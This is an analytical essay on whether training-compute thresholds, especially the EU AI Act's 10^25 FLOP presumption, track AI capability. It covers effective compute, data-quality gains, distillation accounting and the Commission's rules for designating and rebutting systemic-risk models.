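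Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may be less efficient than they appear. Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers tune them to public benchmarks more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on private tests that developers can't train for. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scores on the index rose by about a point a month, so the extra four months of lag on private tests corresponds to perhaps four points. Subtracting four points from DeepSeek-V3's score would put it behind GPT-4.5, though not far behind for a model trained with about a hundredth of the compute. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B is less affected because both models are open-weight.

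### The critics' case and its dated examples

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024) is the best-known case against compute thresholds. Its central argument is that risk depends on the rate of return on compute, meaning how much ability each extra operation adds. Data quality, post-training and architecture change that rate quickly, so a fixed number of operations soon stops corresponding to any particular level of ability. Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that neither the EU nor the US government justified the number it chose.

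Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents much the same argument to policymakers. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models, so the two papers are not fully independent, and Cohere has a commercial interest in how regulators treat developers. The Cohere paper adds a useful comparison with the thresholds that doctors use for low birth weight and that aviation authorities use for the risk of an aircraft hitting an obstacle near an airport. Cohere argues that the quantity measured in both cases has a clear and well-evidenced relationship to harm, and that training compute does not.

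Both documents rely on weak examples. They cite Llama-3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperformed BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But a compute threshold counts operations, not parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion, using 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute, although it has 22 times as many parameters. BLOOM is from 2022 and Aya 23 from 2024, so that comparison also reflects two years of general progress.

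The claim that no model had reached the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP is also out of date. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. These corrections do not justify a fixed threshold, because newer models support Hooker's argument better than the original examples did. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B differ in the number of operations actually used to train them, and they fall on opposite sides of a threshold that is now law.

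### The case that compute still separates the leaders

Defenders of thresholds can still argue that compute identifies the models that matter most. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, concedes that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones. But it maintains that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first.

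Data quality needn't weaken that argument. Every leading developer can filter web text, buy specialist data and generate synthetic text. If they all do it about equally well, compute becomes the main difference between them. Mertens and colleagues' finding about top models fits this account. So does Google DeepMind's explanation in October 2026, reported by Decrypt, that its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend because of more compute and organisational investment, though the company didn't separate the two causes.

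Moonshot's progress also came with scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as by far the largest open-weight model at its release in July 2026, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits the model's success to scaling up data, algorithms, architecture and tools together. 字母榜 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so its training would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Its predecessor Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A run of similar length would put K3.1 Pro almost exactly at the threshold, with more than three times K2's compute.

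Heim, Pilz and Brown argue that two things happen when methods improve for everyone. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that developers who could already reach that level can now exceed it, and those with the most compute go furthest.

The earlier example of a threefold gain from curation illustrates only the access effect. A developer with 4 × 10^24 FLOP reaches the ability that the EU threshold once marked, while its compute stays below the threshold. If a developer with 4 × 10^26 FLOP adopts the same method, it can build a model that would once have taken 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. This is the performance effect, and the larger developer still has 100 times as much compute as the smaller one.

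The performance effect is weaker if an improvement doesn't spread or works better at some scales than others. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, so methods evidently don't spread immediately. Good text is also scarce in the largest training runs, which may make strict filtering less useful to the developers with the most compute.

### Ranking the top and drawing a line

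Defenders of compute as a proxy still have the stronger case for ranking the leading models, but that case is less certain than it was in 2024. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that it used only about a sixth of the compute. That estimate is speculative, so GPT-5 may have used more. Epoch AI has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the strongest models in its data to May 2026. The best models may still be the ones that use the most compute, but outsiders can no longer check this.

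The critics are right that a fixed compute threshold can miss capable models, because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared improvements in method alone cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between roughly 2023 and late 2024. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 at the end. For a modest score of 15 per cent, the smallest sufficient model from a major developer needed one-fiftieth of the compute used by the first model to reach it. That larger figure exaggerates the saving, because Nvidia made the small model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down and distilling a 15-billion-parameter model, and the count appears to leave out the larger model's training.

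Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a model the threshold misses is rarely the first to have a dangerous ability. If closed models above the threshold have it earlier, regulators will have had a chance to test for it. How much warning they get depends on how far behind the missed models are. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months under a stricter definition of catching up. By December the gap was smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

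Three months is enough time to test a closed model and learn what the next open one may be able to do, but it is very little time to write a rule or move a threshold. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can't recall them.

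## Effective compute: correcting the count for efficiency

Because better methods gradually undercut a threshold fixed in FLOP, a regulator could adjust the count for how well a developer used each operation. Researchers call the adjusted figure effective compute. It is training compute times the compute multiplier:

C_eff = m · C

The multiplier m depends on a stated reference method and a stated measure of performance. If P_ref(C) is the performance that the reference method reaches with C operations, and the new model's performance is P, then C_eff is the amount of compute for which

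P_ref(C_eff) = P

Raw compute measures the work that chips did, whereas effective compute usually describes a training run that never took place. Determining effective compute therefore requires measuring the model's performance and knowing the reference curve, because it can't be read from chip logs or calculated from 6ND.

Effective compute restates one performance measure in units of operations, so it isn't an independent measure of capability either. Heim and Koessler point out that it can track risk only as well as that measure does. They also worry that the figure looks more complete than it is, because it seems to combine compute and capability. They consider effective compute based on loss no better a guide than raw training compute. That seems too harsh, since loss on a fixed text can fall when a developer improves its data or architecture, while the raw count stays the same.

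### Matching loss against a reference recipe

The first way to estimate effective compute uses the scaling law for loss:

1. Fix a reference recipe, including the architecture, the training method and the dataset.
2. Train models of increasing size with it and fit the curve L(C) = E + k · C^(−α).
3. Measure the new model's loss, L, on the same held-out text.
4. Solve the curve for compute, which gives C_eff = (k / (L − E))^(1/α).

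Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies calculate effective compute in a similar way, using last year's methods as the reference. In his made-up example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. According to the 2025 scaling curve, the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The new model's effective compute is therefore 10^26 FLOP, which gives a multiplier of about 3.3 over the compute actually used.

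Davidson then imagines training with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP, and supposes that the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. The multiplier is now 2.5, although the methods are the same, because some of them help more in larger runs. A regulator would want the first multiplier to judge the finished 2026 model and the second to predict what a smaller developer could do with the same methods.

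A regulator using loss would need access to the model before post-training, a text that no developer had trained on, and a reference curve. It would also have to correct for differences in how models split text into tokens. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov made this measurement for the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He used text newer than anything the models had seen and adjusted for tokens. For closed models, the developer would have to run the test or let someone else run it.

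The estimate of effective compute is sensitive to small errors. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a 1 per cent error in the removable part of the loss changes the estimate by about 22 per cent. An error in E, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, can matter even more when a model's loss is already close to E.

Data quality causes a more basic problem because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data, so the choice of test text can favour one dataset over another. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, rejected loss as a way to compare models trained on different datasets and used test scores instead. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar objection to OpenAI's loss figures, which were measured on the company's own code, because recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results make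 that objection less serious, because his main result hardly changed whether he measured loss on web text, code or a miscellaneous collection, although results for individual datasets within those groups sometimes differed.

Developers could also raise a model's measured loss on purpose to keep the model below a limit. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. A regulator would notice this, but would probably miss some subtler versions.

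The largest gap in loss-based estimates of effective compute is post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, so a loss-based estimate would give them the same effective compute, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Ivanov found that among 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year with loss held constant. That is 52 per cent of the trend for the best open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, loss misses about half of recent progress.

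### Matching scores on a benchmark index

The second way uses test scores instead of loss. A regulator would fit a curve of score against compute for a set of reference models, then find the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. This estimate includes the effects of post-training because the regulator tests the finished model.

An experiment with a single benchmark shows the calculation in full. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five models with between 5.6 × 10^21 and 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP. They tested each on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, once unaided and once with passages looked up from the same datasets that had supplied its training data. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the unaided scores:

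y = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀(2.48 × 10^22))))

In this equation, y is the share of correct answers, 0.25 is the score expected from guessing, and about 0.94 is the highest score the curve allows. The smallest model scored 0.6063 with the passages. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.6907 gives 0.516, which has log-odds of 0.064. Dividing the log-odds by 0.7968 gives 0.080, so C is 10^0.080 × 2.48 × 10^22, or 2.98 × 10^22 FLOP. This is 5.28 times the compute the model actually used.

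The multiplier rose to 7.17 for the second-smallest model and then fell steadily to 2.88 for the largest. It also varied by subject, and averaged over the five models it was 2.5 for the humanities, 6.2 for science and mathematics, and 9.3 for MMLU's miscellaneous group. For this one technique on one exam, the multiplier ranged from 1.6 to 13.8, depending on model size and subject.

Fang and colleagues got an effective compute multiplier of 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, without further training, by asking it each question several times and taking the most common answer. Letting it look up passages gave a multiplier of 2.8. A regulator would have to decide which of these aids to allow, and that decision could change a model's official compute more than a year of progress in training methods would. Heim and Koessler add that nobody agrees on when to measure performance, since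 developers keep improving a model after its main training run.

Converting test scores to compute works badly when scores are near the maximum. On the curve from Fang and colleagues, a rise from 60 to 62 per cent corresponds to 1.4 times the compute, but a rise from 90 to 92 corresponds to almost eight times. An index of many benchmarks can keep adding harder ones. However, a regulator would still need compute figures for the reference models, and many developers keep those figures secret.

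A regulator that has reliable scores may not need to convert them into operations. The conversion allows comparison with an existing compute threshold, and developers can use the fitted curve to forecast a planned run. But converting the scores adds the reference curve's errors to those of the tests, and a threshold set directly on scores would avoid these added errors.

### Applying a yearly factor to everyone

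The third way needs no measurement of the model. A regulator estimates that training methods in general become g times as efficient each year, then multiplies every developer's compute by g for each year since a starting date:

C_eff = C · g^t

Here t is the number of years. Dividing the threshold by g^t has the same effect. The regulator needs only the ordinary compute count and a date, so it can calculate the adjusted figure before training, and outsiders can check that figure as easily as the raw count.

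The same formula gives the drift of an unadjusted threshold. The table lists the compute needed in later years for an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start.

| Growth in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| Triples each year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Tenfold each year | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |

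If efficiency doubles every year, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is eight times too high after three years, or 27 times too high if efficiency triples every year.

Lowering the threshold as fast as efficiency grows would keep it tied to one level of ability, but it would bring in many more developers. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $260,000, and chips are getting cheaper too. Heim and Koessler therefore treat growing efficiency as a reason both to lower a threshold and to raise it. They think a threshold might need to fall at most as fast as efficiency grows, because society may meanwhile learn to cope with models of a given ability.

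They also describe a threshold that moves automatically with the largest training run, for example by staying a factor of ten below it. This threshold would rise as developers used more compute, whereas a correction for efficiency would lower it. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to focus on the leading developers or on a fixed level of ability before it chooses a formula.

### How fast efficiency grows, and how much comes from data

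Recent estimates of g run from just under 2 to about 10. The lowest comes from Patel and Han, who combined each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to corpora such as UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick pages from much larger web scrapes. Patel and Han trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP and averaged each model's scores on ten fairly easy tests.

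At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, since adding their effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The product of the two multipliers is about 44, or 1.9 a year, with data contributing about 1.5 a year and recipes about 1.2. Because the factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where data accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain.

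If the 7.5-fold saving that Mertens and colleagues attributed to shared methods took two years, it works out at about 2.7-fold a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies. He suspects these come from the first of his two calculations, in which compute grows along with the methods and makes some of them look better.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) comes closer to accounting for architecture. It compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Once the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove is subtracted, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the gap was about 77-fold. In 2024, Ho and colleagues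 had estimated a 60-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. Other changes, such as a better method of adjusting the parameters, gave about the same gain at every scale.

Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement. Patel and Han's study period begins in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, so it excludes the largest known gain from architecture. Studies that compare losses tend to hold the dataset constant, so they miss improvements in data. Patel and Han varied the data and measured test scores, and many of the newer datasets were made with filters designed to raise such scores.

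Scale also matters, because Patel and Han's largest runs used only a millionth of the EU threshold. They suspect that data quality helps small models most, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. They also think their figure of 3.7 understates the value of work on recipes, much of which went into making very large training runs possible. A method that stops a run from failing on thousands of chips shows no benefit in a run that needs only a few.

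The factor for data may not shrink at larger scales, though. OpenWebText, which dates from 2019, contains only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion, so the dataset was large enough for Patel and Han's experiment. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 5.8 trillion, or some 640 passes through OpenWebText. At that scale, the factor for newer data relative to OpenWebText would probably be far more than 12, mainly because there is so much more newer data, but it could be much less relative to a large, poorly filtered dataset.

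The claim that most efficiency progress comes from data is well supported for small models trained on public datasets after 2019. No comparable evidence exists for the largest commercial models because their developers don't publish matched runs.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

A yearly factor assumes steady growth, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first estimated the speed-up at about seven times and later at four to ten times, depending on how they fitted the trend.

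The figures don't show whether OpenAI had found much better data, because they give each model's loss but not how much of the change came from larger training runs, new architectures or new data. Dividing effective compute by raw compute would separate efficiency from scale. Separating the effect of data from everything else would then require matched runs on the old and new datasets.

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an alternative explanation based mostly on scale and timing. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power took effect at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around that time as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the break reflects a backlog,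 and projecting the new rate forward would be a mistake.

Techkoll reports that two broader measures of capability, Epoch AI's index and METR's, show no break at the point where loss fell. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so test scores can rise while loss barely changes, or loss can fall while scores barely change. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less distinctly, but its figures come from a different dataset, so the two companies' series can't be compared directly.

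Capability scores also accelerated earlier, around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found signs of this in three of four metrics. The exception came from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A regulator who set g from the years when OpenAI's loss was flat would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025, and one who set it from the months after February 2026 might overstate later progress. Patel and Han raise the possibility that AI systems will take over the testing of datasets, which could greatly speed up the gains from data.

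### How AI companies have used effective compute

The large AI companies' first safety policies used effective compute to decide when to retest a model. In 2023, Anthropic committed to repeating its tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI after every doubling. In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to do so after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval for retesting, to catch improvements from fine-tuning that effective compute might not reflect.

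Effective compute works better for this purpose than for a law. A company has its own scaling curves, compares each model with its own previous one, and can keep the same reference for as long as it likes. If its estimate is wrong by a factor of two, it runs the tests somewhat early or late. In a law, the same error could decide whether a developer has any duties at all.

The companies' newer proposals use loss directly instead of converting it into operations. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, summarises the plan as a promise by each company not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor what its models do well enough. He welcomes shared measures but objects that large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly raised capability while hardly changing loss.

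A limit on pretraining loss could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. According to Lorica, Anthropic raised both concerns in its reply. Ivanov's figures suggest that capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if they apply to the leading companies. He adds that a slowdown of that size might still be worthwhile.

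### Effective compute as a legal test

A law would have to state the reference method, because a multiplier has no meaning without one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP on a dataset as good as the best public one of 2025, and Patel and Han's factor of 12 holds at that scale. The model's effective compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP measured against 2019 data, which is above the EU threshold, but only 10^24 measured against 2025 data, which is well below it. A developer allowed to choose the reference would pick the strongest recent one to keep its count low.

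A regulator could prevent this by publishing a reference recipe and training the models itself. At Heim and Koessler's prices, runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would together cost less than $1 million, excluding staff. That is a small sum for a government, and the runs would give everyone the same curve up to a tenth of the EU threshold.

Even with a common curve, the multiplier would vary by ability and model size. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the lookup method improved the largest model's answers as much as using 1.6 times the compute would have in the humanities, and 3.5 times in science and mathematics. The law would have to specify which subjects count, and a multiplier for general knowledge would not reflect an unusual amount of virology in a model's data.

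Developers also have commercial reasons to keep the necessary information secret. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce this problem, but outsiders who can check a raw compute count could not check the multiplier.

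Estimates based on loss or test scores also come too late for a law that requires precautions during training. A developer can forecast a model's loss from smaller runs, but the regulator would then depend on the developer's forecast.

The yearly factor avoids nearly all of these difficulties, and it is the only version a regulator could apply now. But it multiplies every count from the same year by the same number, so it can't distinguish between two developers who use equal compute on good and bad data. In the earlier comparison, the updated DeepSeek-V3 came out eight months after the weaker Llama 3.1-405B. If efficiency triples every year, adjusting for those eight months multiplies DeepSeek-V3's count by 2.1, from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 6.9 × 10^24. That still leaves the stronger model below the EU threshold and the weaker one above it. A factor large enough to raise DeepSeek-V3 above the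 threshold would also have raised Llama 4 Scout above it, even though Scout scored almost seven points lower with slightly more compute.

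## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption with data criteria behind it

The EU AI Act sets its threshold in raw training operations, with no adjustment for how efficiently a developer used them. A developer can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can apply the same classification to a model below it. Data quality can serve as evidence in either case, so on paper the Act can account for differences in data quality that the threshold misses.

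### What crossing 10^25 FLOP means

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The law uses compute as a proxy for this test, presuming that a model meets it once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

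The level of capability that test requires will change as models improve, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The compute figure, however, stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run begins, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. The notification has to give the compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. Under the guidelines, a developer doesn't have to provide any information about the training data unless it contests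 the classification.

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. The developer also has the duties that come with any general-purpose model, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk.

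The Commission also uses compute to set the lower boundary. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative, so the rules exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech but cover an exceptionally versatile model trained with less than 10^23.

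### Arguing a model out of the class

A developer that notifies the Commission can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, and in its guidelines the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark scores to support it. The Commission also strongly advises the developer to include any other information that bears on capability, such as "data curation and processing techniques". A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on poor data could therefore cite that data to help explain why the model is weak.

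The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer that wasted 10^26 operations would therefore find the presumption harder to rebut than one that wasted 2 × 10^25, even if the two models were equally weak. All the duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

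The Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for excluding a capable model from the systemic-risk category, although they count towards the developer's duty to reduce risks. Removing hazardous biology from the training data would probably count as a safeguard, since it is meant to make the model safer. Rebuttal can therefore account for differences in general data quality, but hardly for differences in data mix. That seems right for models whose weights anyone can download, because O'Brien and colleagues needed few resources to restore a model's knowledge of a subject they had filtered out.

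### Bringing in a model from below

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the threshold is meant to catch. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the training compute and "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens".

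The example in that last criterion is unhelpful because a token count measures a dataset's size, not its quality. Neither the annex nor the guidelines define quality or give a way to measure it. The Commission would have to argue for itself that a dataset was unusually good, and the most convincing evidence would be the model's test scores. Those scores already count under another criterion, so the data criterion adds little. It could matter more before a model is finished, when there are no scores yet.

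Recital 111 in the Act's preamble calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so the Commission needn't prove that data quality alone was decisive. One Commission question-and-answer page also mentions the number of users and access to tools, and according to another, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

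Designation applies only to general-purpose models. The guidelines exclude models built only to play chess or predict the weather, and they would presumably also exclude a model that only reads and writes protein sequences, however hazardous the sequences in its training data.

The other limit is the comparison with the most advanced models. In December 2026 Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models. A strict reader of the Act could argue that such a model doesn't match the most advanced ones, so the Commission can't designate it on capability alone. The Commission could answer that a model three months behind is still "equivalent", or it could rely on the model's impact, which is a separate ground. This ground may matter most for open-weight models, because many people can use and modify them even when they trail the most advanced models.

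### Which operations the Commission counts

The Act counts the compute used for everything intended to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines generalize this, saying that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Every operation counts equally, whatever the numerical precision of the chips. Developers can estimate the total from the model's design, using C = 6ND where it fits, or from hardware records. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the average share of that speed they reached.

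The compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the total if the public can't access the data, and this includes compute for samples the developer discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer must also count the compute used to train any existing weights that it merges into its model or uses as a starting point.

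The Commission leaves out several things that earlier parts of the argument showed to be important:

- **Public synthetic data.** Developers needn't count the compute used to generate it, because they may be unable to tell it from other public data.
- **Teachers and reward models.** The compute used to train them is excluded, even though a student can gain a lot from a strong teacher.
- **Research.** Experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them don't count, so the work of finding a better data recipe is free.

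Neither list includes running a large model over billions of web pages to pick the good ones. This compute seems to count under the general rule, since the selection improves the model.

The developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent, in its own best judgement. That margin is reasonable for a figure that may predate the training run, but it is as large as some of the effects discussed here. A developer could honestly report a run that took 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP as 8.3 × 10^24.

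### The student and the teacher under these rules

In the earlier example, a 30-billion-parameter student was trained partly on text from a much larger teacher, whose training took 10^26 FLOP. The student's total compute under the guidelines depends on how the developer obtained and used the teacher's output.

| How the student learned from the teacher | Counted total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
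| A trillion tokens from a public dataset | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| A trillion private tokens, all kept | 3.5 × 10^24 | No |
| A trillion private tokens, one attempt in ten kept | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The teacher's probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens | 1.47 × 10^25 | Probably |

The last row is uncertain because the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but don't mention the compute used to run it during distillation. Under the general rule, the compute used to run the teacher should count because it contributes directly to what the student learns.

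The first and third rows show an odd incentive to publish training data. On a literal reading, a developer that generated ten trillion tokens and kept one trillion could lower its count from 1.07 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^24 by publishing the trillion it kept, even though the student model would be exactly the same. Most developers would rather keep a valuable dataset secret, and the Commission would probably object to publication for this purpose, but the text doesn't rule it out.

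In every row the student is far above 10^23 FLOP, so it is at least a general-purpose model, and its developer has the ordinary duties even when the stricter ones don't apply. The teacher is well above 10^25, so its developer should notify the Commission if it is on the EU market. It might count as on the market even if it is kept in-house. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. Generating the training data for a commercial student might be such a process.

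It is unclear whether a student model inherits the teacher's classification when the same developer made both. It would if it counted as a version of the teacher. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as a technique that makes models hard to tell apart. But a student with its own 15-trillion-token pretraining run looks more like a new model, and the exclusion of the teacher's training compute would make little sense if every such student inherited the teacher's classification.

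### Developers who modify someone else's model

A company that fine-tunes another company's model doesn't normally take on the original developer's duties. The European Commission considers it the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier becomes the new model's provider once it uses more than 10^25 FLOP of its own. If the modifier can't determine or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

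If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier exceeds the one-third threshold, the law presumes the new model has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. That reasoning concerns the quantity of new data, but a small amount of the right data can change a model a great deal. O'Brien and colleagues' further training on hazardous biology used 0.06 per cent of the original compute, and the one-third threshold is more than 500 times higher. The reinforcement learning that made R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so it would also have stayed below the threshold if an outside company had done it.

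Because the one-third share is only indicative, the Commission could still hold a modifier responsible for a small change with large effects. But it would first have to find out about the change, and a modifier below the threshold has no duty to report it.

The rules also seem to leave a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The combined compute is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company never crossed the threshold, and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so by the indicative rule it isn't the provider of a new model. The Commission would have to designate the model or argue that the modification was significant for some other reason.

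### The position in late 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require developers to reduce risks, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information.

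In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission writes that its AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers technical discussions with developers and will resort to its new formal powers where those discussions fall short. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply.

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to both Llama 3.1-405B and the updated DeepSeek-V3, the two models compared earlier, if their developers offered them in the EU at release. The threshold puts the two models in different legal categories, but the stricter duties don't yet have their full effect on either.

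In 2026 the EU also amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the amendment responds to problems such as missing technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the Act. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no amendment to Article 51 or Article 52, and the threshold is still 10^25.

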